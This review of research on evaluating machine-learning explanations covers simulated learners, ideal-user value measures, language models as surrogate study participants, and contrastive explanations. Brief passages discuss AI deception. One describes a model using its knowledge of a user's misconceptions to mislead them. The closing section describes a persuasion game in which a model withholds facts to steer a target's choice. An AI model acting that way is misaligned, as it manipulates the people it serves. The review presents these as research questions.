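| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Finding a data bug | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
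| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME was the best explanation for counterfactual reasoning and the worst for finding the bug, so which explanation is best depends on the task. The counterfactual result makes sense because LIME's weights approximate how the output changes when the inputs change slightly. A positive SHAP score means that the feature's current value raises the output, but a larger value might lower it.

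The agent scored perfectly in forward simulation because LIME's display included the approximate model's prediction, which the agent could copy. The display came from Hase and Bansal's user study, which this task copied. When the agent received only the weights, its accuracy fell to 96.3%.

SimEvals can also inform other decisions about a study, such as how many explanations to show participants at once. The agent often missed the data bug when given explanations for only one or ten people at a time, but it nearly always found the bug when given SHAP or GAM explanations for 100 or more. The researchers therefore gave participants scatter plots that combined 1,000 explanations.

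### How well the agents matched people

Yang and colleagues (2022) objected that Chen's group, in an earlier version of this work, had compared its simulations with people only qualitatively, using data from other laboratories. They also argued that the agent was itself a black box, so it could not guide the design of better explanations and might not work in new settings.

The final paper answers part of the objection. Chen's group ran its own human studies on counterfactual reasoning and the data bug, with 20 people for each type of explanation. In both studies, participants did significantly better with the explanations the agent had favoured than with the others. Only the human results for forward simulation came from another laboratory.

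The comparison is still qualitative. The researchers checked whether large differences between the agent's scores also appeared in people's scores, but they did not try to predict people's accuracy. They warn against reading the agent's accuracy as a forecast. In counterfactual reasoning with LIME, for example, the agent scored 99.7% and people 69.4%. The order of the agent's scores in the other three conditions was SHAP, GAM and no explanation, and the order of people's scores was the reverse. None of those smaller differences was significant among people, so they may be noise.

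Two successes of this kind are encouraging but could be luck. The researchers compared three explanations with a baseline for each task. Someone who knew how many of the three would help, but guessed at random which ones, would be right one time in three on each task and one time in nine on both.

The agent is also a neural network whose reasoning is hard to inspect. This matters little for screening, since a researcher can test the chosen explanations on people anyway, but it matters more when the agent and people disagree. In a pilot study, many people misread the instructions and concluded that a positive importance score for length meant that a longer item would cost more. The agent could not make this mistake, because it was never given the instructions. The researchers shortened the instructions so that people would learn from feedback instead.

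*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied SimEvals to fraud detection. The agent's results did not differ significantly between three types of explanation, which matches the finding of an earlier user study. This match is weak support for SimEvals, because both results could be due to small samples. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, concludes that simulations like this cannot yet replace people, partly because they leave out cognitive biases. Chen's group agrees and presents SimEvals as preparation for a user study.

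### The ideal user

A trained agent's score depends on its design and on how much data it has. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman avoid this by comparing people with an ideal user who knows how often each situation occurs and always makes the best decision. The expected score of an ideal user who sees the information $V$ is:

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s) \mid v\right]\right]$$

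Here $v$ is what the user sees in one case, $a$ is an action, $s$ is the true state of the world, and $u(a,s)$ is the score for taking that action in that state. For each $v$, the ideal user chooses the action with the highest expected score, and the formula averages these expected scores over all cases.

Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and a user must accept or reject each answer. An ideal user who sees no explanation accepts everything and is right 70% of the time. Now suppose that the explanation looks suspicious in 60% of the AI's errors and 10% of its correct answers. In 100 cases, this gives:

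| | AI is right | AI is wrong | Best decision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation looks suspicious | 7 | 18 | Reject | 18 |
| Explanation looks normal | 63 | 12 | Accept | 63 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | | 81 |

The explanation raises the ideal user's rate of correct decisions from 0.70 to 0.81. If people who see it reach 0.74, that is 4 of the possible 11 percentage points of improvement, or about a third.

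The value of an explanation also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong answer were ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the ideal user would reject every answer, even when the explanation looked normal. The same explanation would then have no value, because it could never change the user's decision.

So far, the ideal user has seen only the explanation. Guo and his co-authors prove that an ideal user who can also see all the features of a case gains nothing from an explanation computed from those features and the AI's prediction. The explanation contains only information that the user already has. Anyone who expects such explanations to help people is therefore assuming that people can't fully use the information they have.

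Similarly, Pruthi's student models needed less help to predict the teacher when they had more training data. In a question-answering task, explanations raised the best student's score by 7.9 points with 250 training examples and by 2.9 points with 4,000, but gave no benefit with 16,000.

The paper distinguishes three quantities:

| Quantity | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|
| Theoretic value | An ideal user who sees the features, and one who knows only how often each state occurs |
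| Human-complementary value | An ideal user who sees the features, and one who sees only the decisions people make without the explanation |
| Behavioural value | People who see the explanation, and people who do not |

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation because it depends only on the decision and the features. If it is small, no explanation of those features can help much, and a user study may be a waste of money. A researcher can compare explanations by calculating how much an ideal user would gain from each one, either alone or in addition to people's own decisions.

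The researchers applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and their unaided decisions contained little useful information. Heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points and examples by 8. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Almost none of the explanations added useful information to what people had already worked out, and accuracy changed by between -2 and +1 percentage points. The researchers say their method would have predicted this failure.

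The results for deceptive reviews are less conclusive. Heatmaps that highlighted random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points, and the confidence intervals for random and real heatmaps overlapped. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from highlighting of any kind, perhaps because it made people read more carefully.

The method also values an explanation by the information it contains about each case, but some useful messages contain no such information. For example, "this AI is wrong 30% of the time" is the same for every case, so it cannot help an ideal user who already knows the error rate, but it could help a person who trusts the AI too much. *Explanations are a Means to an End* makes this criticism of methods that, like SimEvals, measure how well a learner can predict the answer from the explanation.

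### Why people fall short

The gap between 0.74 and 0.81 shows that people could make better decisions, but not why they don't. Quite different groups of users would produce it:

| Users | Suspicious explanations that lead to rejection | Normal explanations that lead to rejection | Rate of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone overlooks most of the suspicious signs | 9 of 25 | 0 of 75 | 0.74 |
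| Everyone sees the signs but is too distrustful | 25 of 25 | 10 of 75 | 0.74 |
| 36% decide ideally, and 64% have too much faith in the AI | 9 of 25 on average | 0 of 75 | 0.74 |

The last group has a mistaken prior. Someone who believes that the AI is right 90% of the time can interpret a suspicious explanation perfectly and still accept the answer. For her, the probability of an error rises from 10% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40%, which is too low to justify rejection. In this example, anybody who thinks the AI is right more than about 86% of the time will accept every answer, even when the explanation is suspicious. Telling these people the true error rate would fix the problem without any change to the explanation, but it would not help people who overlook the warning signs.

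Counting each type of rejection separately would identify the distrustful users. The other two groups have the same totals, so a researcher would have to look at individuals to tell them apart. If people are overlooking something, each person will reject some of the suspicious cases, whereas if they have a mistaken prior, some people will reject all of them and others none. Asking people how often they think the AI is right would test for a mistaken prior more directly.

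The gap also does not show that the explanation caused the improvement. People who can examine the case itself may reach 0.74, or exceed 0.81, without looking at the explanation. If a comparison group without explanations scored 0.66, the explanation would have added 8 percentage points, not 4. If that group scored 0.74, the explanation would have added nothing.

### Does a more correct explanation help people more?

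Researchers often evaluate explanations without any learner, using computed scores for *correctness* (also called faithfulness), which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the target system's output. Developers who try to raise these scores usually assume that more correct explanations help people more.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with a preregistered study of 200 people. Participants saw a wavy line of 200 points and predicted whether an AI would assign it to Class A or Class B. The answer depended on a 30-point stretch that had a peak in Class A and a valley in Class B. Similar peaks and valleys occurred elsewhere by chance, so people needed a heatmap to find the right stretch.

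There was no real AI in the experiment. The researchers fixed the rule themselves so that they could control exactly how correct each heatmap was. They moved the highlighted region sideways until it overlapped with the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and each participant saw only one of these levels. After 20 training trials with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without it:

| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average fidelity | Participants who described the rule correctly |
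|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Fidelity was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, and lower at 70% than at 85%. The difference of 6.6 percentage points between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

Baer and colleagues found no meaningful difference in fidelity between 70% and 55% correctness, and they interpret the pattern as a threshold below which further losses of correctness hardly matter. A simpler reading is that fidelity was already too close to chance to fall much further. At 70% correctness, people were only 4.4 percentage points above chance, and the researchers had defined a meaningful difference as 10 points, so fidelity could not have dropped that far unless the worst heatmaps had led people to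 do worse than guessing.

Even when the heatmaps were 100% correct, only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, and many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 correctly described what distinguished the classes. The other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule, or may have been unable to put it into words.

An ideal learner would probably have lost much less than people did. At 70% correctness, the highlighted region was only 9 points from the true one, so a learner that knew about these shifts could have searched a little to either side. The researchers did not run a simulated learner on the heatmaps, so they could not tell how much of people's loss came from information the shift removed and how much from information people failed to use.

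The study had no group without heatmaps, so it also cannot show whether poor heatmaps were worse than none. Real methods may make errors other than a sideways shift, and people often use prior knowledge, which this task deliberately excluded. Still, a developer who improves a method's correctness score from 55% to 70% should not assume that users will notice any benefit.

### Optimising for the wrong learner

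Pruthi and colleagues suggest using a simulated student's progress as feedback to train a program that generates explanations. This would make the evaluation much more useful if the student learns as people do. Otherwise, the program will also learn to exploit the student's quirks, and the scores will rise without any benefit to people.

A simulated agent that receives a feature attribution as a list of numbers can distinguish 0.31 from 0.32 as easily as 0.1 from 0.9. An explainer optimised for this agent could encode the answer in differences too small for anyone to see on a bar chart. It could also add more and more features, because an agent with enough data can benefit from details that would overwhelm a person. Chen and colleagues limited their counterfactual task to two features after people in pilot studies struggled with three or more.

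Even the type of model used as the simulated learner can change which explanation seems best. Chen's group replaced the neural network in the counterfactual task with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. After 16 training examples with LIME, LightGBM scored 48%, compared with 94.5% for the neural network. After 64 examples, both were nearly perfect. Human participants had 15 training examples, so a developer who gave LightGBM about the same number would have rejected LIME, the only explanation that helped people.

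Several precautions can reduce the risk. Pruthi and colleagues restrict explanations to formats people can understand, and recommend averaging over a varied set of students. Chen and colleagues recommend checking that explanations are faithful to the target system, since an agent can learn to use a consistently misleading explanation. A developer can also round the numbers to the precision a person could read from the screen, or use a learner with human limits, such as the simulated participants in CoAX, which forget old cases.

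None of these precautions guarantees that the learner resembles people in the respect that matters. In the 2021 photograph experiment, simulated explainee fidelity was far higher than people's. A developer who optimises explanations for a simulated learner therefore needs to test the explanations on people periodically.

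## Can language models stand in for human explainees?

The trained agents in SimEvals do not receive the instructions given to participants, and each new task requires a new agent. A language model can process the same instructions, case and explanation as a person and answer in words, so researchers have begun to use language models as surrogate participants.

Researchers can use a language model in place of a human explainee in two ways. The model can *perform* the participant's task, for example by predicting a network's output after studying a feature attribution, or it can *grade* the explanation, for example by giving it 5 out of 7 for clarity. Its predictions can be checked against the network's actual outputs, but its grades are opinions, and it can give high marks to an explanation that teaches nobody anything.

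According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, De Bona and colleagues (2024) were the first to show that language models could reproduce the conclusions of an XAI user study. They used a single study with two factors and checked whether the same statistical effects appeared.

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale, running 24,560 variations of their experiment with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. They compared explanations based on *concepts*, which group many features of a text into broader ideas. The language model reads a description of the task and examples of the target system's outputs, then predicts the system's outputs for new texts. Like the student models of Pruthi and colleagues, it sees no explanations while it makes these predictions. Poché and colleagues report that language models ranked the explanation methods consistently, but the models could agree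 with one another and still differ from people. For evidence of agreement with people, they cite De Bona's study.

### Five human studies and 14 language models

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* compares language models with people more broadly. It adapts five published studies for 14 multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. The original studies covered teaching (Warren, Byrne and Keane, 2024), reliance (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), engagement (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2000), model improvement (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) and *recourse*, which is advice about how to reverse an AI's decision (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024).

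In four of the studies, the researchers tested whether the language models ranked the explanations in the same order as people did, using Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and -1 for reversed ones. They did not expect the models to match people's scores. The recourse result is based on a different measure.

| Study | What people did | What the language models did | Average ρ |
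|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Learned about blood alcohol content from counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or neither | Learned an invented rule with unnamed features | 0.71 |
| Reliance | Classified people's incomes with no AI, with an AI and feature attributions, or with an AI and similar examples | The same task, with reconstructed cases | 0.67 |
| Engagement | Rated how likely they were to see a recommended film, given one of 21 explanations | Rated six of the explanations, without the film's real title | 0.76 |
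| Model improvement | Edited training data to make a classifier more accurate, using one of three dashboards | Proposed edits to a public diabetes dataset | 0.57 |
| Recourse | Rated their willingness to follow advice after an AI rejected their loan application | Rated 200 plans based on German credit data | 0.51 |

The average over all five studies was 0.65. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall score, 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B the lowest, 0.31. Larger or newer models did not always score higher, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.71.

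### When a ranking survives the surrogate's errors

A surrogate can get every score wrong and still put the explanations in the right order. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* states a condition that guarantees this. Let $\mu_H(\xi)$ be people's average score with explanation $\xi$, and let $\epsilon(\xi)$ be the amount by which the surrogate's average differs from it. If people do better with explanation *i* than with explanation *j*, the surrogate will too as long as

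$$|\epsilon(\xi_i) - \epsilon(\xi_j)| < |\mu_H(\xi_i) - \mu_H(\xi_j)|$$

The difference between the surrogate's two errors must therefore be smaller than the human gap. An error that is the same for both explanations cancels out, however large it is.

In the teaching study, people answered 63.6% of the test questions correctly after counterfactual explanations and 59.0% after no explanation, a gap of 4.6 percentage points. Three invented surrogates illustrate what can happen:

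| | Counterfactual | No explanation | Errors | Difference between errors | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 63.6% | 59.0% | | | |
| Surrogate A | 85% | 82% | 21.4 and 23.0 | 1.6 | Preserved |
| Surrogate B | 80% | 82% | 16.4 and 23.0 | 6.6 | Reversed |
| Surrogate C | 90% | 75% | 26.4 and 16.0 | 10.4 | Preserved |

Surrogate A does far better than people on both, but the order is the same. The condition is sufficient for getting the order right but not necessary. Surrogate C fails it and still gets the order right, because its errors exaggerate the gap seen in people instead of closing it.

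Developers also cannot check this condition in advance, because measuring the errors requires the human averages that the surrogate is supposed to make unnecessary. They can only judge whether the condition is likely to hold. The researchers expect it to hold more often when the explanations are very different in kind, and their data give some support to the idea that large human differences are easier to reproduce. Across 26 pairs of experimental conditions from four of the studies, the size of the human difference correlated at 0.54 with the share of language models that ordered the pair correctly. Many of those pairs share a condition, so they are not 26 independent tests.

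This limits how much human testing a surrogate can save. When one explanation is much better than another, a small human study would probably show it. Comparisons close enough to require hundreds of participants are also the ones a surrogate's errors can most easily reverse.

### How strong the evidence is

The teaching, reliance and model-improvement studies each rank only three conditions. Three of the six possible orders give a ρ of 0.5 or more, so a random order would reach that threshold half the time.

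A ρ of 0.5 also means that two neighbouring conditions have swapped places in the ranking. A developer who wants the best explanation will still pick it if the swap is between second and third, but not if it is between first and second. On the reliance task, nine of the 14 language models scored exactly 0.5.

The combined results are still better than chance. Of the 42 rankings from the three studies and 14 models, 18 match the human order exactly, compared with the seven expected from random orders. But the models all worked on the same materials, so their successes are not independent. In the teaching task, the control condition contained five labelled cases, and the counterfactual condition added an altered version of each with the opposite label, making ten. Almost any capable learner would benefit from twice as many cases, whether or not it learned as people do. A simple trained classifier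 would be a useful baseline, because if it also reproduced the human order, the language models' success would be little evidence that they resemble people.

The human rankings are uncertain too. In the teaching study, the causal group scored 61.4%, about 2 percentage points from each of the other groups. The researchers note that not every difference in the human rankings was necessarily statistically significant, but they calculated their confidence intervals as if the rankings were fixed. A language model would receive the maximum score for matching a human ranking even if that ranking arose by chance.

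The language models failed most clearly on the model improvement task. In the original study, 70 healthcare professionals did best with a dashboard that combined information about the training data and the classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored -0.50 on this task, although both had reproduced the human order perfectly on teaching and reliance. Success on one task therefore doesn't guarantee success on another.

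Even the good scores on this task are uncertain. Qwen3.5 122B scored a perfect 1.00, but with a 95% interval from -1.00 to 1.00. Each model had five attempts to improve the classifier. In an audit of 420 fourth attempts, only 40 beat the best result so far, and 19 of those did so by classifying just one more of the 116 test cases correctly. When improvements are this rare and small, chance can decide which dashboard ranks first.

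The recourse figure measures how strongly each language model's own willingness to follow advice fell as its plans required larger changes. It does not measure agreement with people, because the materials from Tominaga and colleagues' study were unavailable. That study had found a moderate tendency for people to be less willing to follow advice that required larger changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest correlation, 0.76, but if people's is only moderate, a model with 0.50 might resemble them more. Without recourse, the overall average would be about 0.68.

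### Prior beliefs and variety

The reliance study originally had a second task, in which participants read short biographies and identified each subject's profession. The language models had more relevant knowledge than the participants and did so well without help that explanations could make little difference, so the researchers left the task out of their main analysis.

A correct ranking cannot reveal such a difference in starting beliefs. Suppose explanation A is six times as probable if the right answer is true as if it is false, and explanation B is twice as probable. Someone whose prior for the right answer is 0.20 reaches 0.60 with A and 0.33 with B. A surrogate with a prior of 0.70 reaches 0.93 and 0.82. Both do better with A, as would anyone with a prior strictly between 0 and 1. But a developer who used the surrogate to check whether B was good enough would conclude that it was,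 while the person would still believe the wrong answer.

The adaptations also removed some of the details that people would have prior beliefs about. Unnamed features replaced alcohol and body weight, and a placeholder replaced the film's title. These are sensible precautions against memorised data and personal taste, but they leave untested whether a language model's answers would reflect the same expectations as people's.

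Nor does asking one language model the same question many times produce a varied group of people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* divides the variation in people's responses into two parts:

$$\sigma_H^2(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \xi, \eta)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_{\eta}\left(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \xi, \eta]\right)$$

Here $y$ is a response and $\eta$ stands for a person's lasting characteristics, such as expertise. The first term measures how much the same person's answers vary, and the second measures how much people differ from one another. If half the participants always rate an explanation 2 and the other half always rate it 6, all the variation is in the second term. If a language model answers 2 or 6 at random, its ratings have the same average and total variation, but there are no novices or experts whom an explainer could learn to treat differently.

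The researchers also looked for signs that language models give reasons similar to people's. They sorted 13 comments from participants in the recourse study, such as remarks that a change would be easy or that a loan was not worth the trouble, into eight themes. A language model then labelled 420 of the surrogates' written answers. Ten of the 14 models reliably rated their willingness to follow a plan higher when they called it easy, and 11 rated it lower when they complained of disproportionate effort. The other themes gave mixed results or were too rare to assess. This suggests that the models' stated reasons fit their ratings in a recognisable way, but the researchers call the evidence preliminary and do not claim that people and models reach their answers by similar processes.

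### Do people and language models answer alike?

An average can hide disagreement on nearly every case. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared individual answers. Participants read a yes/no question and a language model's answer, then predicted how the model would answer a follow-up question. They made this prediction first without the model's explanation of its original answer, and then with it.

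In one example, the model's answer is that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up question is whether they could if someone altered them to match the size, shape and weight of real pins. The explanation refers to shape and weight, which suggests that the answer might change, but it also includes the points that Oscars are awards and that the game would damage them.

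The human study had 28 participants and used explanations written by GPT-4. Two other language models, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1, acted as judges and made the same kind of prediction.

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People's fidelity | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| People's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Agreement between people and the weaker judge | 60.1% | 59.1% |
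| Agreement between people and the stronger judge | 56.6% | 56.6% |

The first three rows give the paper's overall figures, and the last averages its results for seven kinds of follow-up question. Agreement by chance would be 50%, so neither judge's answers would help a researcher much in predicting a person's. The stronger judge was better at predicting GPT-4 but slightly worse at matching people, so a more capable language model is not necessarily a better surrogate participant.

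The explanations made people much more confident but raised their fidelity by only 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance in a study of this size. The judges seemed to benefit far more. Averaged over explanations by three language models, the gain was about 31 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger.

Those gains are not comparable, because people had to guess when unsure, while the judges could decline to answer and were marked wrong when they did. For GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and follow-up questions written by GPT-4, the weaker judge's fidelity rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, but the share of questions it answered also rose, from 56.6% to 91.4%. On the questions it did answer, its fidelity rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, its overall fidelity would have risen from about 69% to 85%, so around half of the 33-point gain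 comes from counting refusals as wrong.

People gained most from explanations, 6 points, when the follow-up question supplied extra facts, but both judges gained least on those questions when given GPT-4's explanations. The differences in people's gains are too small to rank the question types firmly, but they give no sign that the judges could have predicted where explanations would help people. Hong and Roth conclude that the choice of follow-up questions affects how useful an explanation appears, so researchers should treat that choice as part of the evaluation.

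### Language models as graders

In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 38 participants predicted the species of an iris from its measurements, with a LIME explanation, similar examples or no explanation. They then rated what they had seen on five scales. GPT-4o and a smaller model, Mistral, each completed the whole study 38 times.

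The researchers compared the conditions with the F statistic, which is about 1 when conditions make no difference and grows as the differences between conditions become larger relative to the variation within them. For accuracy, F was 6.47 for people, which was significant, and 1.00 for GPT-4o. A researcher who had tested only GPT-4o would have concluded that the explanations did not matter. An F of exactly 1.00 also results if all but one of the 114 accuracy scores are identical, so GPT-4o may have given almost the same answers every time.

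For ratings of how understandable the explanations were, F was 22.86 for people and 5,385 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ratings either differed much more between conditions, or varied much less from one run to the next, or both. Thirty-eight runs of one model are a poor imitation of 38 people. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can assess explanations on subjective scales but cannot yet replace human judges.

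*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 only to grade explanations. The model rated them on eight qualities, such as clarity and usefulness for action, while playing a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.69. This is encouraging, but the 48 human participants rated only six explanations, all from one case about whether a customer would leave a telephone company.

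The end-user role generally produced the lowest ratings. This shows that assigning a role affects the ratings, but it does not show that real end users would give similar ones.

Faithfulness is even harder to grade. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings with a computed test that removes the supposedly important features and measures how much the target system's output changes. The correlation was -0.13. The ratings had a correlation of 0.75 with how stable the feature ranking was when the input changed slightly, although the researchers warn that this may partly reflect a general difference between SHAP and LIME. A grader that sees an explanation and some background can judge whether the explanation sounds plausible, but cannot run the target system to check whether it is faithful.

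### Using surrogates before a human study

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* does not expect language models to replace user studies. It compares the models with the computed scores that much XAI research relies on, such as the number of features a counterfactual changes. Unlike a score, a model at least attempts the task a person would use the explanation for, and it can do so overnight for many candidate explanations. This could help researchers decide which explanations are worth testing on people.

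They recommend including a condition without explanations, averaging over several wordings of the prompt and, where possible, trying several families of language model. About 100 responses per condition recovered 93% of the pairwise orders that a model gave in the full data, and 300 recovered 97%. These figures measure only how closely a model agrees with itself, so collecting more responses will make its ranking more stable but won't correct a wrong one.

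Other checks were reassuring but narrow. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to recall the published film ratings, its answers correlated only weakly with the real ones (0.21), though data can influence a model even if the model cannot recite it. GPT-5 mini's most common answer stayed the same in 148 of 150 cases after small changes of wording. Companies can update the models they offer online, which may change the results. The five models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because anyone can keep a fixed copy.

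The researchers also warn that treating a language model's agreement as a substitute for human evidence could favour explanations that work well for models but poorly for the people affected. A developer who uses a surrogate to shortlist explanations can guard against this by also testing a few of the rejected ones on people, because testing only the shortlist would not show whether the surrogate had discarded a better explanation.

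## What happens when explanations are tailored to a model of the person's beliefs?

Surrogate participants help a developer choose explanations before anyone uses the system. An explainer can also use a model of the person while they make a decision with the AI's help. In the simplest version, the explainer predicts the person's likely answer and explains why the AI's answer is different.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) by asking people to choose the best exercise for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes exercising indoors and in groups. The AI recommends pilates, but many people would choose resistance training. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, while a *contrastive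 explanation* covers only how pilates differs from an alternative, called the *foil*, which here is resistance training.

### Predicting the likely mistake

To build their explainee model, the researchers asked 20 people to each choose exercises for five characters from a list of seven exercises, without help. The researchers then used these choices to set the weights of a linear model that scored each exercise by how well it suited a character's fitness, goals and preferences. When predicting which of two exercises a person would prefer, the model was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

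A second model had the same structure but took its weights from an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement. The explainer used this model to compare the AI's recommendation with the foil. Some invented scores for Natalie show how the explanation depends on the foil:

| What Natalie wants | Pilates | Resistance training | Bicycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building muscle | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
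| Flexibility | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor exercise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Pilates scores 0.8 higher than resistance training on flexibility but 0.3 lower on muscle. The explanation therefore gives flexibility as the reason to choose pilates and includes the fact that resistance training builds more muscle. It leaves out indoor exercise because both options suit Natalie equally well in that respect. If pilates were compared with bicycling instead, the explanation would mention all three factors. GPT-4 turned these differences into sentences.

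The foil had to differ from the AI's recommendation. For 60% of 50 new characters, the explainee model's first choice matched the expert model's, so the explainer used the explainee model's second choice as the foil. The explainer therefore predicted a mistake the person was likely to make, which was often not their most likely answer.

The 60% also shows how a model of average behaviour can differ from the people whose behaviour it averages, who chose the right exercise only 30% of the time on average. Their individual mistakes partly cancelled out in the model, so it did the task better than they did but predicted poorly what any one of them would choose.

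### Effects on accuracy and skill

The main experiment had 628 participants, after the researchers excluded 172 for reasons such as answering too fast. Everyone answered five questions without help, then 14 with the help their group received, then five more without help. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was right on 10 of the 14 questions. The scores below are adjusted for performance on the first five questions:

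| Help received | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, with the predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrastive, with the person's own answer as the foil | 43% | 59% |

People who had seen contrastive explanations with the predicted foil did significantly better afterwards than those who had seen ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). The difference was 8 percentage points, or 0.4 of a question out of five. The advantage over people who had no help was larger but is less certain, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% from the groups with AI help but not from the group without it.

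While the AI was helping, accuracy was 56% with the predicted foil and 58% with ordinary explanations. The difference was not significant, but the data do not rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

The comparison with random foils best tests whether predicting people's mistakes helped. Explanations that contrasted the answer with a random foil raised the later score by 2 points over ordinary explanations. Using the predicted foil instead added another 6 points, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that even a random exercise was a fairly sensible alternative, and that modeling each individual might work better than modeling the average person.

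The results for the group whose own answers served as foils give some reason to doubt the value of individual models. The explanations were based on each person's actual answer, yet this group later scored no higher than people who saw predicted foils. The comparison is imperfect because the group saw explanations only after committing to an answer, and anyone who had agreed with the AI got an ordinary explanation. The group also felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw predicted foils.

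Contrastive explanations also did not make people less likely to follow bad advice. When the simulated AI was wrong, it recommended the mistake that the explainee model predicted was most likely, and the foil was a less common mistake, so the explanation compared two wrong answers. An explainer that always treats the AI's answer as correct cannot help when the person and the AI make the same mistake.

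The experiment covered one task and measured what people learned about exercise immediately afterwards. It did not test whether they could predict the AI's recommendations. The results support tailoring as a way to improve people's judgement about the world, but do not show whether it improves their mental model of the AI.

### A language model that keeps a model of the user

A conversation can reveal much more about what a person has understood than a single prediction of a likely mistake. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should explain itself through conversation. It would keep a model of what the user knows and misunderstands, revise it over many turns, and offer clarifications without being asked. The user would in turn develop a better mental model of the language model.

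The explainee model could be explicit, like the partner models that track a listener's understanding during a dialogue. It could also be implicit. A language model that avoids technical terms because the user said earlier that they had never studied physics is already using a simple model of the user.

The Google DeepMind researchers expect tailoring explanations to a person's beliefs to be more efficient than explaining everything to everyone. They also hope it could teach people things that no human yet knows. In earlier research, chess grandmasters learned new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person. The researchers suggest that a conversational version could identify that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then set puzzles just beyond the player's ability. They also suggest that a model trained on a project's whole history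 could point out patterns its developers had missed.

These examples are hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiment. Kim and colleagues also describe several obstacles:

- **Evaluation.** The user's replies shape each explanation, so no two people receive the same one. This makes controlled comparisons and replication difficult. Language models could play the user in early tests, but a surrogate that learns differently from people would steer the conversation differently too.
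- **Self-knowledge.** Language models often do not know why they behave as they do. A perfect model of the user would not help an explainer that has nothing accurate to say.
- **Completeness.** A conversation can easily miss important behaviour that nobody thinks to discuss.
- **Deception.** A model that wants to mislead the user could use its knowledge of their misconceptions to do so. The researchers say that conversation may then be the wrong tool, and that examining the model's internal workings is better suited to safety-critical uses.

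They also suggest combining the two approaches. Researchers could alter parts of a model's internal workings while asking it to explain the effects, and compare its answers with what they observe. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with that evidence. This is reasonable, but an inconsistent answer could equally come from an honest model that does not understand itself.

### Persuasion without a plan for the listener

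The proposal assumes that an effective explainer needs a model of the user. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied a related question about persuasion by testing whether o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, could find out what somebody knows and wants and use this to change their choice.

In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. In one example, the proposals affect the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust. The persuader wants proposal A and knows every effect of all three, while the target knows only some of them and starts out preferring C. If the target hears that A speeds up development and C reduces safety, it switches to A. If it also hears everything about B, it chooses B. The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and withhold others.

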